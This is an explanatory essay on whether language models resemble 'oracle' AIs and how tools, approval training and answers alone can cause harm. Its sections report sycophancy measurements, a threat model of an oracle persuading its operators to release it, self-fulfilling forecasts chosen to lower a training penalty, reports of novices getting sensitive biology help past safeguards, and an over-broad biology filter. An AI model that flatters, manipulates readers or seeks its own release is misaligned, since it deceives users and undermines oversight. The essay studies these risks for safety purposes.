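# Language Models as Oracles, and What Calculators, Web Search and Actions Change

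## What is an oracle AI, and how does a language model answer a question?

An oracle AI is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It doesn't send messages, move money or run machinery. A person reads its answer and decides what to do. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping capable AI systems from doing harm, and the first people to develop it had in mind hypothetical machines far more intelligent than any human. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also take in questions and return text, so many people have thought them safer than machines that act. Developers now connect these models to calculators, search engines, email accounts and payment services, so it matters how closely they resemble oracles.

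### The oracle and its relatives

The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, *Minds and Machines*, 2012), defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early discussion took place.

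They make three assumptions about how engineers would build the oracle. It runs on a machine of limited physical extent, such as a computer in a room, so there is a boundary to guard. Its operators can shut it down or reset it without destroying the hardware, and then start it again. Its background knowledge is in a separate read-only module that the operators can connect or disconnect. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, gives one reason for resetting the oracle after each run: it then has less chance to build up a long-term plan.

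The companion paper also explains why someone would want such a restricted machine. Libertarians, communists, nationalists and religious groups would each write different values into an autonomous AI that they considered safe, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. A safe oracle is therefore much easier to define, though that doesn't make it easy to build. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude only that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI, while remaining potentially dangerous.

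Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes four types of advanced AI, which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be far in the future. A tool AI has no goals of its own; it computes and presents options, and a human decides whether to carry one out.

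If a woman in London has to be at a meeting in Edinburgh at two o'clock on Tuesday, she can ask an oracle which train to catch, and it replies that the eight o'clock will get her there in time. A tool AI lists all the morning trains with their prices and changes, ranked however she asks, and she picks one. In both cases she still has to buy the ticket herself. If she tells a genie to get her to the meeting on time, it buys the ticket and stops. A sovereign in charge of her working life acts without being asked. It finds the meeting in her calendar, buys the ticket, moves a dentist's appointment that clashes, and then starts on next week's schedule.

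These types overlap. Grace reports Bostrom's view that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and that each type could more or less imitate the others. If someone consults an oracle at every step and always obeys it, much of the result will be the same as if a genie had acted. A genie that describes its plan and waits for approval restores some of the human check that an oracle allows. Bostrom also counted the pocket calculator as an existing oracle, superhuman within a very narrow field. By 2024 writers were applying the labels to commercial products. Quillette (2024) called ChatGPT an oracle and classed OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can link to actions, as genies.

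The definition of an oracle restricts a machine's output but not how it works inside. The machine could be a tool without goals or a rational agent that is only allowed to answer questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that an oracle without goals was possible. In a passage that Grace quotes, he argues that a powerful question-answerer must direct its thinking, because it has to choose what to find out and pick the right answer from an immense number of wrong ones. He says people overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal, even though it depends on a lot of goal-directed machinery in the brain and the watch.

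### How a language model produces an answer

Nobody designed language models to fit the theory of oracles. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely each one is to come next. Given the words "The next train to Edinburgh leaves at", a model might put 20 per cent on "nine", 15 per cent on "ten" and next to nothing on "purple" (the figures are only illustrative). An ordinary program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A reply of three hundred words takes roughly four hundred rounds of this. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product

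p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

so that each token depends on the question and on everything in the answer before it.

The probabilities come from training. Developers give the model the beginning of a passage from a very large body of text and score its prediction of the next token. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over a vast number of passages. Grammar, geography and the way people write timetables all help with the prediction, so the parameters come to reflect them. The result is close to what LessWrong classes as a "predictor", a kind of oracle that takes in a body of data and gives a probability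 distribution over further data.

After this stage, a model continues text, and it answers a question only where an answer is the likely continuation. If it is given an exam question, it may well produce more questions, since exam questions tend to come in lists. So developers train it further to imitate good replies that people wrote. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely, with scores that reflect which replies human raters prefer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes predicting how a text continues and giving answers that raters will like as the main driving forces of learning in current general-purpose systems.

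Some companies publish a description of the assistant they are trying to produce. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the ...". They also warn that training is difficult and that Claude might not always behave as described.

Assistant training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still produces text one token at a time. Many current models write a long stretch of working before the reply, also one token at a time. In the simplest arrangement, a chat program then shows the reply on a screen, where somebody reads it, and nothing else happens. The model's parameters do not change as people use it, so the chat program keeps a record of the conversation and supplies the earlier exchanges again with each new question.

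### What happens in a tool call

A model in this simple arrangement can describe Tuesday's trains only from patterns in its training text, which may be a year out of date. To give a current answer, it needs a tool, which is a function that an outside program runs on request. That program, called the scaffold, is ordinary software that also feeds the model text and returns the function's results to it. Suppose the scaffold offers one function, which looks up train times. A single use goes as follows.

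1. The scaffold puts a description of the function into the model's input: its name, what it returns, and the details it needs, here two stations and a date.
2. The woman asks which train will get her to Edinburgh by two on Tuesday. The scaffold adds her question to the text and runs the model.
3. The model produces tokens as usual. Developers have trained it on examples of tool use, so the likely continuation at this point is a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that gives the name of the function, the two stations and the date.
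4. The scaffold recognises the format, pauses the model and reads off the details. It may check them against a list of permitted calls, or ask the woman to approve.
5. The scaffold runs the function, which sends a query to the railway's computer and receives a list of trains.
6. The scaffold adds the list to the text, with a label that marks it as the function's result.
7. The scaffold runs the model again on the longer text. The model continues with another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again, or with a reply to the woman, in which case it ends.

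Even when it uses tools, the model only emits text. A tool call has no effect until a program, the scaffold, carries it out. The engineers who write the scaffold decide which text has which effect, so the same model can be part of one system that only talks and another that spends money. The separation between text and effect offers limited reassurance, because when a scaffold runs every call automatically, the effect follows within a fraction of a second and no person reviews the call first.

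A user could turn any system that answers questions well into an agent in the same way. An agent here means a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human involvement between them. The user could keep asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, have external scaffolding carry out each answer, and feed in the new observations. Bengio and colleagues concede that this would work even with the non-agentic question-answerer they propose.

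How much a tool call can do depends on the function behind it. A calculation tool computes a result from its input and does nothing else. It could add up the woman's travelling time, including the walk from the station. A reading tool, such as the timetable function, fetches information from outside the model. An action tool, such as a function that buys the ticket, changes something outside the model. Calls to all three look much alike in the model's output, where each is a name followed by a few details. Buying the ticket takes the same seven steps as looking up the train, and only the fifth step has a different consequence.

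*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) surveys some 177,000 published tools and sorts them in nearly the same way, into reasoning, perception and action tools. The match is weakest for calculators, because Stein's reasoning category is much broader and includes tools that analyse concepts as well as data. Stein also separates narrow tools from general ones. A tool that sends cryptocurrency through one service is narrow, while one that controls a mouse or a web browser is general, because it can be used for so much of what people do at a computer.

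General-purpose tools can fit more than one category. A browser can both read pages and place orders. A tool that runs code is a calculation tool if the code is confined to a closed environment, and an action tool if the code can reach the user's files. Tools are best classified by the most they can do in the setting where they run, not by their names.

### What a tool adds to a model

Agency distinguishes an agent from a system that only answers questions, and it comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues divide it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

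Intelligence covers knowledge, memory, learning and the ability to reason with what one has learned. A system's affordances are the effects it can have on the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but, as they put it, has no affordances.

A system is goal-directed, on their account, if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, has no such preference if its training rewarded only accurate probabilities, but it has one if it artificially gives one category double weight. By this standard a language model that has learned only to predict human text is not goal-directed, though assistant training typically makes it so. A scaffold can also write a goal into the input of a pure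 text predictor, and the model will continue with what a person who had that goal would probably have written. The scaffold and model together then pursue the goal, although nobody trained the model to do so.

The definition also narrows the dispute over Yudkowsky's objection. A machine that searches for the right answer does select among possibilities, as Yudkowsky insists. But if it selects answers for their accuracy, without regard to the effects of someone reading them, it is not goal-directed in the sense of Bengio and colleagues. The remaining question, which can't be settled by definition, is whether a very capable system would keep selecting answers that way.

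Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three components to pose the danger that concerns them most, an AI that escapes human control, and that removing any one would prevent most forms of it. A tool directly alters only one component, affordances. Adding a payment function to a model doesn't change its parameters or any goal-directedness it gained from training. Stein makes a similar distinction. An agent's tools define the actions open to it, the complexity of the goals it can pursue depends on the underlying model and its memory, and its autonomy depends on how people configure the system. For example, voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri wait for the user at most steps, while a coding agent such as Claude Code can take many steps from a single instruction.

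The word "directly" matters in that claim, because a model and a tool together can solve problems that the model alone cannot. A search result adds facts to the text that the model's training never supplied, and a calculator returns products that the model might have got wrong. Someone who counts the combination as one system could fairly call it more intelligent. Tools also differ in how many affordances they add. A calculator adds almost none, a payment function adds many, and internet access, as Bengio and colleagues stress, adds more than people tend to assume, since the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely. Bengio and colleagues also point out that even an AI confined to a closed computing environment has some affordances, because its human operators read what it writes and may act on it.

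## In what sense is a language model without tools an oracle?

People who call a chatbot an oracle tend to mean that it only outputs answers, that its answers are meant to be true, and that it has no stake in what they cause. The 2012 definition by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom includes only the first of these properties. People would like an oracle to have the other two as well, but a machine can have any one of the three without the others. A gauge that measures a river and closes a flood barrier is accurate and has no stake in the result, but it does more than answer. A program that prints propaganda only produces text, but its makers choose every line for its effect on readers.

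A language model can also have some of the three properties without the others, even in the simplest arrangement, where it has no tools and a person reads each reply.

### Text as the only output

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) compares language models directly with the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012. It defines a "language agent" as a machine learning system that can act only by giving text to a human, and a "delegate agent" as one that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. The paper uses "agent" loosely, to include systems that may pursue no goal. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the oracle was at least as intelligent as a human and was limited to questions and answers. Kenton and colleagues drop both assumptions, so their analysis covers GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, and programs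 that play text-based games.

A definition of an oracle that doesn't require a question-and-answer format fits the way people use chatbots. They ask for stories, computer code and letters of complaint, and the chatbot often replies with a question. A chat model outputs only text, and answers are one kind of text. A letter that the user signs and posts has a wider effect than an answer about a train time, but in both cases it is a person who acts on the text.

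Only some of the physical safeguards proposed in 2012 are in place for language models. Resetting is easy, since a new conversation starts from the same parameters with none of the earlier text. But the box is mostly gone. A company runs many copies of its model in several data centres, and the replies go to the general public rather than to a few trained operators.

Kenton and colleagues say language agents are arguably safer than delegate agents, because a system that can only write cannot take an unwanted physical action, and a more restricted system seems easier to control. They admit that the line is fuzzy, since somebody can connect the text to machinery, and a sufficiently intelligent system might persuade its operators to do so. A text-only chat model is limited to producing text, but only because of the program around it.

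### Likely answers and true answers

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine things a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They focus on one of these, a predictive model of the world, which they think plausibly describes the language models of the time.

They explain it with a thought experiment from Paul Christiano and colleagues. A system learns to predict the film from a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that hides the theft from the camera, the correct prediction still shows the diamond in its usual place. The system predicts the film perfectly but misleads anyone who relies on it to check on the diamond. A language model's "camera" is the route from events in the world, through people who write about them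 on the internet, to the software that collects and filters what they wrote. The model predicts the text that comes out at the end.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can be from the truth. Suppose that a certain question occurs many times in the training text, and that a fraction q of the passages continue with a popular mistake while the rest give the right answer. If the model gives the mistake a probability of p, its average penalty is

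−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q, and the penalty is lowest there. If 30 per cent of the passages contain the mistake, the best possible predictor repeats it 30 per cent of the time, even if other parts of the training text contain everything it needs to work out the right answer.

The user's wording changes which continuations are likely, because the model treats it as evidence about what sort of document it is continuing. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to announce a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. A report with that heading is more likely to claim success. The new heading didn't make the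 claim true, and as Hubinger and colleagues point out, nobody could tell from the text whether it was the model's best attempt.

The simulator account, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022 and Hubinger and colleagues draw on, starts from the same training but emphasizes the characters in the text. On this view, the model is like the laws of physics, and the people whose words it produces are like the things that move according to those laws. A falling stone and a hunting cat both follow the laws of physics, but only the cat has a goal, and that goal is not part of the laws. Similarly, one model can write the lines of a careful doctor and of a quack without having either character's aims. An oracle is another character that a prompt can call up, for example by presenting a list of questions with correct answers, which the model then continues as such a list would probably continue.

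Hubinger and colleagues reject one version of this idea, in which the model imitates one writer at a time and needs to represent only that writer. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to represent those too, probably in detail near the writer and coarsely further away. Under either account, training on text alone rewards the likely continuation, which is only sometimes a true answer.

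Assistant training narrows the gap by an amount that depends on who or what scores the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes rewards from mechanical checks, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics, from rewards that reflect human raters' preferences. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A correct proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model trained against one learns to aim at right answers in that area. A model trained on raters' opinions learns to aim at answers that raters think are right, which amounts to aiming at right answers only where the raters know more than the model or look things up.

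### The forklift and its driver

A chat model is thus a text predictor with further training, and opinions differ on how much that training matters. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, argues that most of such a system's intelligence still lies in a predictor without goals. He compares intelligence to physical strength. With a forklift, Barak could lift more than a champion strongwoman, although the forklift has no goals of its own. The strength belongs to the driver and the machine together. The large pre-trained predictor is the forklift, and its driver may be a human or an AI agent made from the same predictor by fine-tuning or prompting.

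His main argument is that a developer can run trillions of training steps on a fixed body of text, because the text supplies a target for every token. Nobody could run that many if the system had to act in the world and wait for a reward each time. In a reply to a reader, Barak estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, with a light "adapter" added to make it a useful chatbot. He infers that many agents with competing aims could use the same predictor, which makes a single dominant AI less likely, though he adds that a world of many agents might be no safer.

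The estimate dates from 2023, and developers have since moved much more of their computation into reinforcement learning. Even if the estimate is right, it is a poor guide to whether a chat model has a stake in its answers. One commenter on Barak's essay doubted how much follows from the claim that most of the intelligence comes from prediction. The forklift comparison suggests a reason for that doubt, since a driver weighs very little compared with the machine but still decides where the load goes. Likewise, if the last thousandth of the training determines which of many possible answers the user sees, that is the part to examine when judging whether the model has a stake in them.

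### What approval rewards

While a model learns to predict text, its predictions don't affect the text it sees next, because people wrote all of that text beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues call the ideal result myopic, meaning that the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can, even when a less accurate one would make later predictions easier.

Training on approval scores an answer by the impression it makes on a reader. Usually a second program, called a reward model, learns what raters tend to favour from many of their comparisons and then does most of the scoring. An answer can make a good impression by being correct, but also by agreeing with what the reader already thinks. The tendency to agree with users when they are wrong is called sycophancy.

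Shapira and colleagues work out when approval training makes this tendency stronger. In the idealised case, training turns the original probability of an answer y into

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(βr)

where r is the reward that y receives and β measures how hard the training pushes. Take a user who states a false belief, and a model that originally agrees in 20 per cent of its answers. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, then with β = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises to 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or about 40 per cent. With β = 2 it is 65 per cent. If the rewards are the other way round, β = 1 brings it down to about 8 per cent. A model that almost never agreed in the first place hardly changes, since there is very little agreement for the training to multiply.

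So the result depends on which kind of answer gets the higher reward, and Shapira and colleagues measured this for publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had an ordinary assistant write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the assistant became more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. A version trained with full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version before that training.

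Training for approval therefore pushes towards correction more often than not, at least on questions with a definite answer. But it still selects answers for their effect on a score that stands in for a reader's opinion.

The formula is also relevant to the dispute about what a chat model is. It keeps the original predictor and reweights its answers, so one can describe the trained assistant as a predictor of text that raters would like. Hubinger and colleagues regard this kind of fine-tuning as one way to condition a predictor, but they say they are unsure whether a model is still best described as a predictor after RLHF.

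### Measurements of sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 leading models and humans judged people's conduct. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than humans did, even in cases that involved deception or illegality. The news site The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted human reply on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

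In the same study's experiments, with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the sycophantic answers as better in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. Training might therefore favour such answers, because a developer who uses ratings or return visits to judge a model would be rewarding flattery without intending to.

A model may agree with users more often than humans do because the users are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it ought to correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, labelled the validity of each claim in advance, and sent the messages to 14 models. An automated grader, which matched human judgements in about 92 per cent of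 test cases, marked the replies. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across the models.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models also gave way most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, in 34.2 per cent of cases, compared with 14.0 per cent for users who seemed open to it. All the users were synthetic, so these figures compare models under pressure but don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong.

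Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found evidence that human raters don't account for all of this. In three large collections of human preferences, the favoured answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When a user made a mistaken moral claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries to represent diverse values leaned slightly against it. Training on different raters' preferences would therefore produce different assistants.

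None of these figures proves that a model produces flattery because of its effect on the reader. People flatter each other in ordinary writing, and more so when the reader is easily offended, so a model that only predicted human text would also produce some flattery. We would have to know why a model produced its output to tell whether it was imitating people or influencing the reader's reaction for its own sake.

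### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its way of choosing outputs if those outputs affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because blocking the pipe isn't the reason for its size, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

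Their worked example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this. Choosing left now finds the cheese with probability 0.70, so the mouse starts to go left. The mouse is an agent with respect to the cheese because it changes its choice when the consequences of that choice change.

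A thermostat on its own fails the test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, and that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished system has fixed parameters and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different system if its actions had different effects.

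If newspapers begin to print a pure text predictor's forecasts about banks, a forecast of failure can start a run on the bank. The finished model still gives the same forecasts as before. Repeating the training on the same old text also produces the same parameters, because nothing in that text depends on the effects the forecasts now have. The predictor therefore fails the test even with its training included. It might still make a self-fulfilling prediction, but only in the way that the rock blocks the pipe. The result changes if the developer trains later models on text that earlier forecasts have influenced, or if the developer's staff are counted as part of the system, since they might notice the bank runs and step in.

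An assistant trained on approval, taken together with its training, is an agent with respect to the raters' approval. If raters who used to enjoy agreement came to enjoy being corrected, training would produce an assistant that corrects people more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on a small Llama model, with an automated judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, they trained one copy under a judge that favoured the value and another under a judge that favoured its opposite. In all 20 pairs, the copy whose judge favoured the value agreed inappropriately more often, by 2.95 points on average. They had picked values likely to show the effect, and with randomly chosen values the difference went in both directions. But the copies in each of the 20 pairs differed only in what their judge favoured, and their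 behaviour changed with it.

An assistant trained with a reward model still depends on how its readers react. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation systems safe by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. They note that if the user model is built from records of people's behavior, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and so changes what the system recommends. A reward model that learns from past ratings links an assistant to its readers in the same way.

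The assistant's stake in the effects of its answers is still narrow. Training depends on what the rater notices, usually within minutes of reading the answer. If a pleasant answer later makes the user miss a train, the score doesn't reflect it, and training would produce exactly the same assistant even if pleasant answers always made people miss trains. Approval training therefore rewards flattery, but it doesn't comparably reward long schemes to change events outside the conversation.

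The test's result depends on which variables the modeller includes and where the system's boundary lies, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The test is also awkward to apply to language models, because a person can tell them about a change in the world. If a user explains that her brother always does the opposite of what he is told, and asks what to tell him so that he catches the eight o'clock train, a good chat model will suggest recommending the ten o'clock. The output adapts to its consequences within that conversation, although the model's parameters have not changed. On the simulator account, the adviser in the text passes the test, but the model that writes the adviser's lines does not. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They place language models between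 thermostats and humans, because the models adapt to context but, in their view, know only which responses tend to go with which prompts and not what an action would cause. The example of the brother suggests that this view underrates what current models can work out from a description.

A text-only chat model is therefore an oracle in the 2012 sense, as long as nobody changes the program around it. Its training steered it toward truth to the extent that the scoring could separate true answers from convincing ones, which is easier in mathematics and code than in advice about someone's marriage. That training selected answers for their effect on whoever was scoring them, so the model lacks the indifference that people read into the word "oracle". A very low rate of sycophancy, like the 0.18 per cent that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded, is compatible with this, because the people or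 programs doing the scoring may have given true answers higher scores.

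## What harm can a system do by answers alone?

A system that only answers questions, without using tools, can still do harm through the people who read its answers. It may give someone dangerous knowledge they asked for. An answer may persuade a reader to do something harmful, a forecast may cause the event it predicts, and people may carry out a plan they can't check. Accuracy doesn't always prevent harm, since a correct recipe for a poison is more dangerous than a wrong one.

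### Dangerous knowledge

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what people could already find on the internet. They have studied it most closely in biology, because one person with a dangerous virus could harm a great many others.

The largest trial in a real laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally catch risky requests. Everyone received goals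 but no instructions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

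So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their result makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but a moderate one is still possible. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

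AI helps far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based problems from eight collections relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Experts' scores were available for four of the collections, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information that the models' safeguards were meant to withhold.

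The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons for its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists who used the model wrote significantly better procedures than the six who had only the internet, but they still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and nobody produced a complete procedure. With an earlier model the average was 6.6. The model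 in this trial could also search the web, so the figures don't measure the effect of answers from its own knowledge alone.

By August Anthropic was more worried. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it judged that its newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. Its main defence is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky biology requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, even for students and doctors. The August update reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there. Such a filter can't cleanly separate good uses from bad ones. For example, making a live vaccine also means growing the germ that causes the disease.

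One company's filter also matters less if people can get the same help elsewhere. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether novices planned the reconstruction of a virus better with Beam than with a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection says the trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work.

### Answers that change the reader's mind

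A model can also change what its readers believe. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and recorded how far people's opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion increased the shift in opinion by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model had smaller effects.

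The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The setting was artificial, since people had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot and nobody else was competing for their attention. Still, the results show that a developer can make a text-only model more persuasive but less accurate. Training on users' ratings could do the same unintentionally.

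On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms its users. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the product then abuses that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan violence.

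OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though we can learn little about the heaviest users from an average.

The eight states coordinated, share the same counsel and use long identical passages in their suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the number of suits does not measure the strength of the evidence. Florida had already sued in June. California followed in November with a suit over what it calls deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). To judge whether an answer caused a death or an injury, a court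 has to ask what the person would have done without the answer. Researchers in the biology trials use a control group to answer that kind of question, but a court has no control group for a single case.

The theorists who proposed oracles worried about a more deliberate kind of manipulation. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead its operators to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would give that answer to any question. They chose this pessimistic assumption because a design that is safe under it is also safe with weaker machines. Their evidence that people can be persuaded to release an oracle is thin, consisting of informal games in which one player acted as the oracle, another as the guard, and the guard gave in surprisingly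 often. Ordinary chat training doesn't reward a model for being released, so the assumption describes a machine that somebody might build, and the harms in the lawsuits don't depend on it.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

An oracle could also do harm with a forecast that turns out to be right. Suppose a newspaper prints an oracle's forecast of the chance of a run on a shaky bank. If the forecast is low, most customers leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 10 per cent. If the forecast is high, they hurry to withdraw it, and the chance is 98 per cent. The oracle can therefore announce either 10 per cent or 98 per cent and be accurate.

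Now suppose that its developer scores it by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. When the forecast p is also the true chance, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the high one, less than a quarter as much. An oracle that minimises its penalty will therefore announce 98 per cent and cause the run. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models leads to the same choice, with expected penalties of about 0.33 for the low forecast and 0.10 for the high one.

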